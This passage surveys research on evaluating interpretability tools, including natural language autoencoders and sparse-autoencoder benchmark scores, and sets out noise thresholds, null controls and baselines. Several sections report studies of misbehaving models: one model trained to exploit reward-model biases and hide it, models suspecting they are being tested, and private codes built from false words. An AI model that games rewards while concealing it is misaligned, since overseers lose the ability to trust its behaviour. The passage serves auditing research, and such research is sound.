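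Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added direction works like a new instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. It would influence the model even if the original text had misdescribed the model's state. A null control could test this by making the same edit to an explanation of an unrelated activation. If the resulting direction were equally effective, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions, but not that the original explanation was true.

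Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the texts showed signs of it on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure fell or stayed level when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it moved as expected when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested.

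Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting could change in the same way. This is a good objection to the comparison between tests and conversations, but a less convincing one to the steering, because the steering direction was the difference between a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a matched control. Even so, the steering shows that the verbaliser can detect the idea of a test when it is present, but not that the model believes it is in one.

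The best evidence of usefulness comes from an auditing game. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because its training data included an invented Oxford study claiming that reward models score such recipes higher. An AI auditor won if it discovered that exploiting these supposed biases was the root cause of the model's behavior. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won 12–15% of the time. Those without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

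The improvement is large, but auditors with NLAs still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The verbaliser started as a copy of the target, which had been trained on the invented study, so its texts could have come partly from that training instead of the activation. However, the texts from an NLA trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, and earlier work had also found no features for them at that layer. If the texts came only from the earlier training, they should have mentioned reward models at both layers. The game therefore supports NLAs as a source of leads, but it did not test whether auditors win more often when FVE is higher.

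Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA output for recurring themes and then confirming them with another method. Šekrst and Geld think this advice is least helpful where people most need it. Researchers can confirm a planned rhyme by steering, but for hidden objectives in an ordinary model they have no planted answer to check against. Šekrst and Geld would report identifying claims separately from characterising claims, and mark a characterising claim as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test.

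### When reconstruction improves but the text does not

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether FVE is at least a good guide to how long an NLA should train. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and scored them on questions like those an auditor might ask. Some were about a blogger's age group, the historical period of a book excerpt or the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen usually answered these more accurately from the NLA's texts than from the documents, so the texts can bring out knowledge that a model has but does not report. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both read the documents, so there is less room for this effect with Opus.

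Another test is about whether a misleading mark beside a wrong option caused Qwen's mistake, which Bazzani and Mossing determined by removing the mark and asking Qwen again. They also tested whether the texts revealed a word that a model had learned to conceal, and whether they named a plausible method when Qwen solved a maths problem without writing out its reasoning.

Averaged over 12 training runs, every score improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the secret-word score kept improving for most of training, while the scores for misleading marks and bloggers' ages stayed flat. The scores for historical period and maths methods declined, even though reconstruction continued to improve.

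This is a case of a proxy diverging from its goal. Early in training, a text that gets the topic right helps both the reconstructor and the auditor. Later, with little room left in the text, the details that most help the reconstructor can differ from those that most help the auditor. Suppose the verbaliser has space for one more phrase. If quoting the last few words reduces the reconstruction error by 0.02 and naming the century reduces it by 0.005, training will favour the quotation, although an auditor might prefer the century. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that useful information disappeared in roughly this way. Someone who picked the version with the highest FVE would then get a worse tool for dating books than someone who had stopped training earlier.

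To reduce false claims, the researchers also added a reward for claims that a language-model judge found accurate. Using this reward for a final 50 training steps made the texts substantially more accurate, with no clear loss except in detecting concepts that the researchers had injected. When they applied a similar reward throughout training, the texts became vague. For a document about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA's text wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the text from the NLA with the added reward referred to a "likely university setting", which is safer but less informative.

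### Scoring information, support and writing separately

A description can be informative and still contain invented claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the source text introduces Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly conveys that someone's real name has just appeared, but gives three wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

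They therefore use a language model to make three separate judgements. To measure how much information the NLA's text contains, the model answers questions from that text alone. To measure how well the source supports the text, it compares each claim with the source. To measure writing quality, it reads only the text and counts defects such as contradictions and repetition.

The information test includes a control for texts that convey only the topic. If the source is "Alice lent Bob a book", the judge also receives the NLA's text for "Bob lent Alice a book". The score is

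$$\log\frac{p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{own text})}{p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{text for the other sentence})}$$

If the judge gives the correct lender a probability of 0.8 with the right text and 0.2 with the other, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. A text that mentions only a loan scores zero. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, the texts became more specific and this score rose from about 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred updates.

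The descriptions also became less reliable during training. FVE correlated at 0.78 to 0.96 with an index of unsupported claims and writing defects. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this does not prove that better reconstruction causes unsupported claims. The result also differs from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that the rate of false claims stayed flat in Claude, perhaps because the models and judges were different.

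A second experiment changed the training objective. Ordinary reconstruction can fail to reward useful information. For example, an activation of length 1 might be equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A text that rules out up and down is informative, but left and right still average to zero, so the lowest expected error for a prediction of length 1 is 2, the same as with no text. Lek and colleagues instead use a version they call Flow-NLA, which adds noise to the activation and rewards texts that help a model remove it. If the noisy activation lies between up and right, a text that rules out up helps the model remove the noise.

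| Model and NLA | Classification accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Anthropic's release | 79.4% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Anthropic's release | 84.7% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B, retrained | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |

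Accuracy hardly differs between NLAs of the same model, but the share of unsupported claims differs by more than 20 percentage points, so a comparison of accuracy alone would miss the improvement. Most claims are still unsupported under the new method. The share of unsupported claims also overstates how many are false, because a correct statement about what the model was about to write could count as unsupported if the source did not imply it.

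### Changing one claim at a time

Inserting false claims is the most direct test of whether FVE can detect them. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced 1,517 specific claims in texts from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA with false alternatives and measured how much each change lowered the reconstruction score. The original texts scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. Paraphrasing the texts barely affected the reconstruction, but hiding the content words ruined it, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the gist.

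The 2% is a lower bound because the method misses a lot. In a related control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test of specific claims missed as often, the true share would be 7 or 8%, which is still low.

The reconstructor can rely on a claim that is false. Dingeto showed this with small models and texts made by filling in templates, where the content of every activation is known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes made of false words that the reconstructor still used. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbaliser, reliance on the coded words fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their value.

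Evidence of private codes in full-sized NLAs is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing Claude's texts, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly. Denamganaï ran the released texts through reconstructors from other NLAs. These did no worse than the original reconstructors on Qwen's texts, but did worse on some of Gemma's.

### Choosing between a true account and a near miss

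Denamganaï tested identification against the ability to tell truth from falsehood, using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and then produced rivals by changing one or two details. A reader of the NLA's text had to rank the true account above eight others. Since some true accounts are recognisable without any evidence, Denamganaï also gave readers shuffled evidence and measured the gain over that null control:

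$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_{\text{shuffled}}}{1 - A_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

Here $A$ is the average share of false accounts that rank below the true one. If $A$ is 0.60 with shuffled evidence and 0.68 with the real text, the gain is 0.08 out of a possible 0.40, or 20%.

When the other accounts came from different conversations, automatic readers of Qwen's texts or activations gained 58–74%. When they were altered versions of the true account, a language-model judge gained only 12% from Qwen's texts and about 25% from Gemma's. The same judge gained 92–100% when it read the conversation, so the task was easy with the right information. The NLA's text was usually enough to identify the conversation, but rarely enough to tell which version of a detail was correct.

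This may be partly because the details are missing from the activation. Dingeto's probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the gist. A verbaliser can't recover missing details, but it could omit them instead of inventing them.

Denamganaï also ran a test much like Bazzani and Mossing's, in which a hint in the prompt sometimes caused the model's answer. The conversation alone did not reveal whether it had, so this is a case where an NLA could give an auditor new information. For both of Denamganaï's models, a linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had mattered. But the NLA's texts never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could recover little of what the probe had found. Missing information therefore does not explain this result, although Bazzani and Mossing had suggested that their own scores stayed flat because activations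 contain little information about such causes.

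## Judging a reported score, step by step

Few papers check a score in more than one or two ways, so readers have to work out for themselves what a reported number supports. Suppose a paper introduces a new way to train SAEs. On SAEBench's automated interpretability test, a dictionary trained in the new way, B, scores 0.86, and an established dictionary, A, scores 0.84. Both cover the same layer of the same model, and each score comes from one run on 1,000 features. The paper concludes that B's features are more interpretable. A reader can check this in six steps:

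1. Name the claim.
2. Find out how the testers built the items.
3. Compare the difference with the noise.
4. Ask for null controls.
5. Look for evidence from known features.
6. Look for a result on a real task, next to a simple baseline.

### The claim and the items

Calling B "more interpretable" could mean that it did better in this run, that it would do better again, that the new training method generally beats the old one, or that B's features are closer to the variables the model uses. The two scores directly show only the first. SAEBench gives the judge 14 windows of text per feature, so a gap of 0.02 over 1,000 features amounts to about 280 more correct answers out of 14,000.

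The next thing to establish is whether A and B took the same test. Van der Ben and colleagues offer a checklist of what papers should report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the testers selected them
- the number of independent draws, with an acknowledgement if there was only one
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

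The checklist leaves out the judge, the choice of inactive passages and the length of the passages. All three can affect scores, so a reader should look for them too.

The same dictionary can score differently under different set-ups. SAEBench reported an interpretability score of 0.828 for a dictionary of about 16,000 units trained on Gemma 2 2B. Chanin got an average of 0.820 with the standard settings and 0.790 with a cheaper version that scored 200 features. These scores span 0.038, nearly twice the gap between A and B. If the paper measured B's score but copied A's from an older publication, the set-up could explain the whole gap.

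Even an identical procedure can favour one dictionary. Suppose A and B both have 32,768 units, but an average token activates 100 units in A and 50 in B. The average unit is then active on 0.31% of tokens in A and 0.15% in B. If these tokens occur independently, a unit from A will be active by chance in an average of about 0.3 more of the ten random windows than a unit from B. A judge who missed all of those extra windows would lower A's score by 0.3/14, or about 0.02. A real judge would catch some of them, but the comparison is much safer if both dictionaries are equally sparse.

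### Comparing the gap with the noise

Chanin provides a working rule, the minimum reliable difference. If repeated runs of a test on one dictionary have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. Chanin's estimate of $\sigma$, called $s$, comes from only five runs. The rule therefore uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty of such a small sample. At the usual 95% level, the difference has to exceed

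$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For automated interpretability, $s$ was 0.004, which gives a minimum reliable difference of 0.016. B leads by 0.02, so it passes.

The minimum lead depends on the test and on the number of features scored. A lead of 0.02 would also pass on the one-unit version of sae-probes, where the minimum is 0.004, but would fail on SAEBench's original one-unit probing test, where the minimum is 0.035. If the paper had scored 200 features instead of 1,000, the standard deviation would be about $\sqrt{5}$ times larger, or 0.009, which would raise the minimum to 0.035, and B would fail.

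Repeatedly scoring the same 1,000 features lowered Chanin's standard deviation to 0.002, which would suggest a minimum of only 0.008. But that figure leaves out chance variation in which features the tester samples, and A and B necessarily have different features.

Averaging over several runs lowers the threshold. If the tester scores each dictionary $S$ times, with new features each time, and estimates $s$ from those runs, the minimum becomes

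$$|\Delta|_S^* = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

This is about $2.27s$ for three runs and $1.46s$ for five, or 0.009 and 0.006 if $s$ is still 0.004. Chanin's text gives smaller multipliers, 1.6 and 1.0, but they do not follow from the formula. Extra runs are cheap. Chanin spent about $30 on the judge to score four dictionaries five times each.

### What a pass leaves open

B's pass means another run of the test on these two dictionaries would probably favour B again. Chanin calls the variation between such runs reseed noise. The rule treats A and B as fixed, so it does not cover retraining them.

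Suppose each method produces three dictionaries. The old method's score 0.84, 0.83 and 0.86, averaging 0.843, and the new method's score 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84, averaging 0.850. The pooled standard deviation is 0.013, so the minimum reliable difference for three dictionaries per method is 2.27 × 0.013, or about 0.029. The averages differ by only 0.007. The original comparison was accurate for the two dictionaries it covered, but it misleadingly suggested a reliable difference between the methods.

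In Chanin's comparison of four close variants of one design, for example, automated interpretability ranked the same variant first in two of three training runs and a different one first in the third. Picking the winner at random each time would produce this two-to-one split 56% of the time. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.67, so the scores weren't pure noise, but one run per variant would have been a poor basis for choosing a winner. Training a dictionary of this kind took about three hours on one high-end graphics processor, so most research groups could do three runs of each method.

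A reader should also ask which other scores the authors computed. If they report only one, they could easily have picked it because it favours their method. About one in 20 comparisons between equally good dictionaries will pass a 95% test by luck, so a paper that computes 34 scores will have one or two false passes on average. Different scores also often disagree, which makes one a weak check on another. When Chanin compared deliberately different dictionaries, the rankings from different scores had an average correlation of 0.44. For the four close variants, it was only 0.08.

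Someone who wants to pick individual features from B needs a different test, Van der Ben and colleagues' stability check. It repeats the scoring with one part of the procedure changed, by default the random draw of passages, because that is the easiest to vary. The intraclass correlation should be at least 0.5, and the lists of top-scoring features should overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. Comparing the wording of the explanations can't replace this check, because explanations can stay very similar while their scores change a lot.

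These thresholds are low, because at an intraclass correlation of 0.5, half of the variation in scores is still noise. Van der Ben and colleagues describe passing as a minimum condition, not a guarantee of validity. None of the four scores in their study reached 0.5 across draws, so rank in a single run is not a reliable basis for choosing features. The comparison of A and B is safer because it uses averages.

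### Asking for null controls

Chen suggests a condition for treating a score as evidence about an explanation. Let $S_{\text{blind}}$ be the best score that any rule in a chosen set can get without reading either the explanation or the text. With the right explanation $e$ and another feature's explanation $\tilde{e}$, the judge should satisfy

$$\text{score}(e) > S_{\text{blind}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{score}(\tilde{e}) \le S_{\text{blind}}$$

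On a typical SAEBench test, a rule that always answers "no" scores 0.714. If B scores 0.86 with its own explanations and 0.70 with shuffled ones, it meets the condition. But if the shuffled explanations score 0.75 for B and 0.72 for A, then the right explanations add 0.11 to B's score and 0.12 to A's, so A does slightly better on the part of the score that depends on the explanations.

Chen also recommends four checks for anyone who builds or reports these tests:

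- **Report the best blind rule beside every score.** This is still necessary with current software. When Chen rebuilt the default test items of EleutherAI's scoring program, every inactive passage had a mark on its 25th token, compared with only 4.3% of active passages. A rule that looked only at that token scored 0.978.
- **Cut passages at random positions, and keep the marker that opens a text when computing activations.** Without that marker, GPT-2 small produces an abnormally large activation on the first real token, about 29 times the typical size. Chen's recomputed feature activity then had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's records. With the marker, it was 0.98.
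- **Mark inactive passages in the same way as active ones.** The number and position of the marks then carry no information about the answer.
- **For simulation, report how much of the correlation comes from within passages.** On 400 neurons, the judge Jev averaged 0.197 and GPT-4 averaged 0.160. Only 0.010 of that lead came from telling tokens apart within a passage. The rest came from recognising which passages were active overall.

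SAEBench shows its windows without marks, so the most useful controls for A and B are the blind rule and the shuffled explanations.

A claim that the new method has learned meaningful features also calls for a comparison with partly random dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues propose a minimal protocol in which researchers train the three frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new method, then score the method and the baselines on every measure used to support the claim. They repeat this with several seeds where they can, and interpret the gap on each measure separately instead of declaring an overall pass or fail.

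The protocol also specifies how to choose the random directions, because a weak baseline would make the new design look better than it is. For the frozen decoder, the directions should vary as the model's activations do. In one comparison, this baseline explained 57% of the variance, compared with 43% when all directions were equally likely. Each dictionary took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so a full set of baselines adds about 36 hours per seed.

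Korznikov and colleagues did not fully follow their own advice on interpretability. Their scores of 0.90 for full training and 0.87 for the best baseline each come from a single run on 200 features. Chanin's noise estimate would put the minimum reliable difference for 200 features at about 0.035, so the gap of 0.03 might not be real. Korznikov and colleagues used 100 passages per feature instead of 14, which should have reduced the noise by an unknown amount. Their result is still a reason for caution about B, whose lead over A is no larger than the gap between a fully trained dictionary and a partly frozen one.

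### Known features and real tasks

Training SAEs with both methods on synthetic activations would show how many of the known features each method recovers. This would test the methods but not the interpretability score, which needs real text. Chanin recommends reporting automated interpretability by default, alongside reconstruction measures, sparse probing and RAVEL's combined score. The recommendation to report automated interpretability rests on the score being repeatable and improving with training, since there is no evidence from known features.

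If B's method recovered more of the known features than A's, that would be evidence, independent of a judge, that B's method is better. If it recovered fewer, B would need to explain why its method does better on real text.

The task comparison should match the intended use and include a method that needs no dictionary. Suppose a company wants to detect harmful requests and allows one false alarm per 100 harmless requests. A detector built from B's features catches 80% of the harmful requests, one built from A's catches 76%, and a linear probe on the raw activations catches 90%. B is better than A here, but the company should use the probe, which a comparison of only A and B would not have shown.

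### What each claim needs

The evidence has to grow with the claim. The table sets out what a careful reader could reasonably ask for.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a high interpretability score contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The description fits the feature | Good results on new passages, including near misses and other kinds of text; much worse results with shuffled explanations; a check for cases where the feature fails to activate | Much of the evidence, if the controls succeed |
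| B beats A | The same test for both; a gap larger than the noise across several trained dictionaries per method; results on the other standard scores | One measure among several |
| These are the model's own variables | Features that reappear after retraining; a clear advantage over partly random dictionaries; edits that change the output as predicted | Little, because the test does not involve the model's output |
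| The tool will help an audit | Auditors who have the tool find more planted faults than auditors with ordinary methods and the same amount of time | A reason to expect that auditors can read the features |
| A safety decision can rest on it | Known rates of missed dangers and false alarms under realistic conditions; an advantage over testing behaviour alone; confirmation by an independent group | Almost nothing by itself |

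A paper can fail to support one row and still support the row above it. If B trained only one dictionary, it can fairly report that this dictionary scored higher, and someone looking for a dictionary to browse might reasonably choose it. The last row is the hardest to satisfy because nobody can count the real dangers that a tool has missed. Researchers can plant faults as a substitute, but these may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training.

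### Interpretability as a form of evaluation

Some researchers hope that interpretability will eventually serve some of the purposes that benchmarks serve now. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can get the same benchmark score in different ways, one by sound reasoning and the other by a brittle shortcut. They argue that interpretability could expose the difference, trace known errors to their causes and predict failures not yet observed. They propose using it alongside benchmarks, and only if claims about a model's internals are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

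A claim is falsifiable if some test could show it to be wrong. Using saliency maps and single neurons as their main cases, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers relied too heavily on intuitions drawn from individual examples. They wanted researchers to use such intuitions to form clear hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the other two conditions with a translation model. The sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" does not specify the doctor's gender, but the Spanish translation must, and the model writes "El doctor". Suppose a neuron causes the masculine form, and in the available data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A judge would then give full marks to both "active on doctors" and "active on males" as descriptions of the neuron, though only the first would suggest that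 the model infers gender from profession. A sentence with a female doctor can distinguish the two, because only the first description predicts that the neuron will be active on it.

Lee and colleagues therefore think an interpretation must be falsifiable and reproducible before anyone acts on it, but that it must also predict what will happen in new conditions. They are less clear about what "reproducible" means. In places it includes holding up on unfamiliar kinds of text, but they later treat both descriptions of the neuron as reproducible, even though only one would hold up on such text. It would be clearer to call a result reproducible only when another run gives the same result, and to count success on unfamiliar text as prediction.

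They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three conditions. They rate SAEs "maybe" on falsifiability and prediction and fail them on reproducibility. Linear probes and similar classifiers pass on reproducibility and get "maybe" on the other two. These ratings are judgements without numerical thresholds. The "maybe" for SAEs on prediction looks too high, because in an experiment by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, SAE explanations did not help anyone predict the effects of prompt edits.

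Prediction is still the most useful of the three conditions for making interpretability more like a capability benchmark, because predictions can be checked. If a researcher uses a dictionary to predict that a model will mistranslate sentences about female doctors, anyone can run 200 such sentences and count the mistakes. A fair test would also ask someone without the dictionary to predict the model's mistakes.
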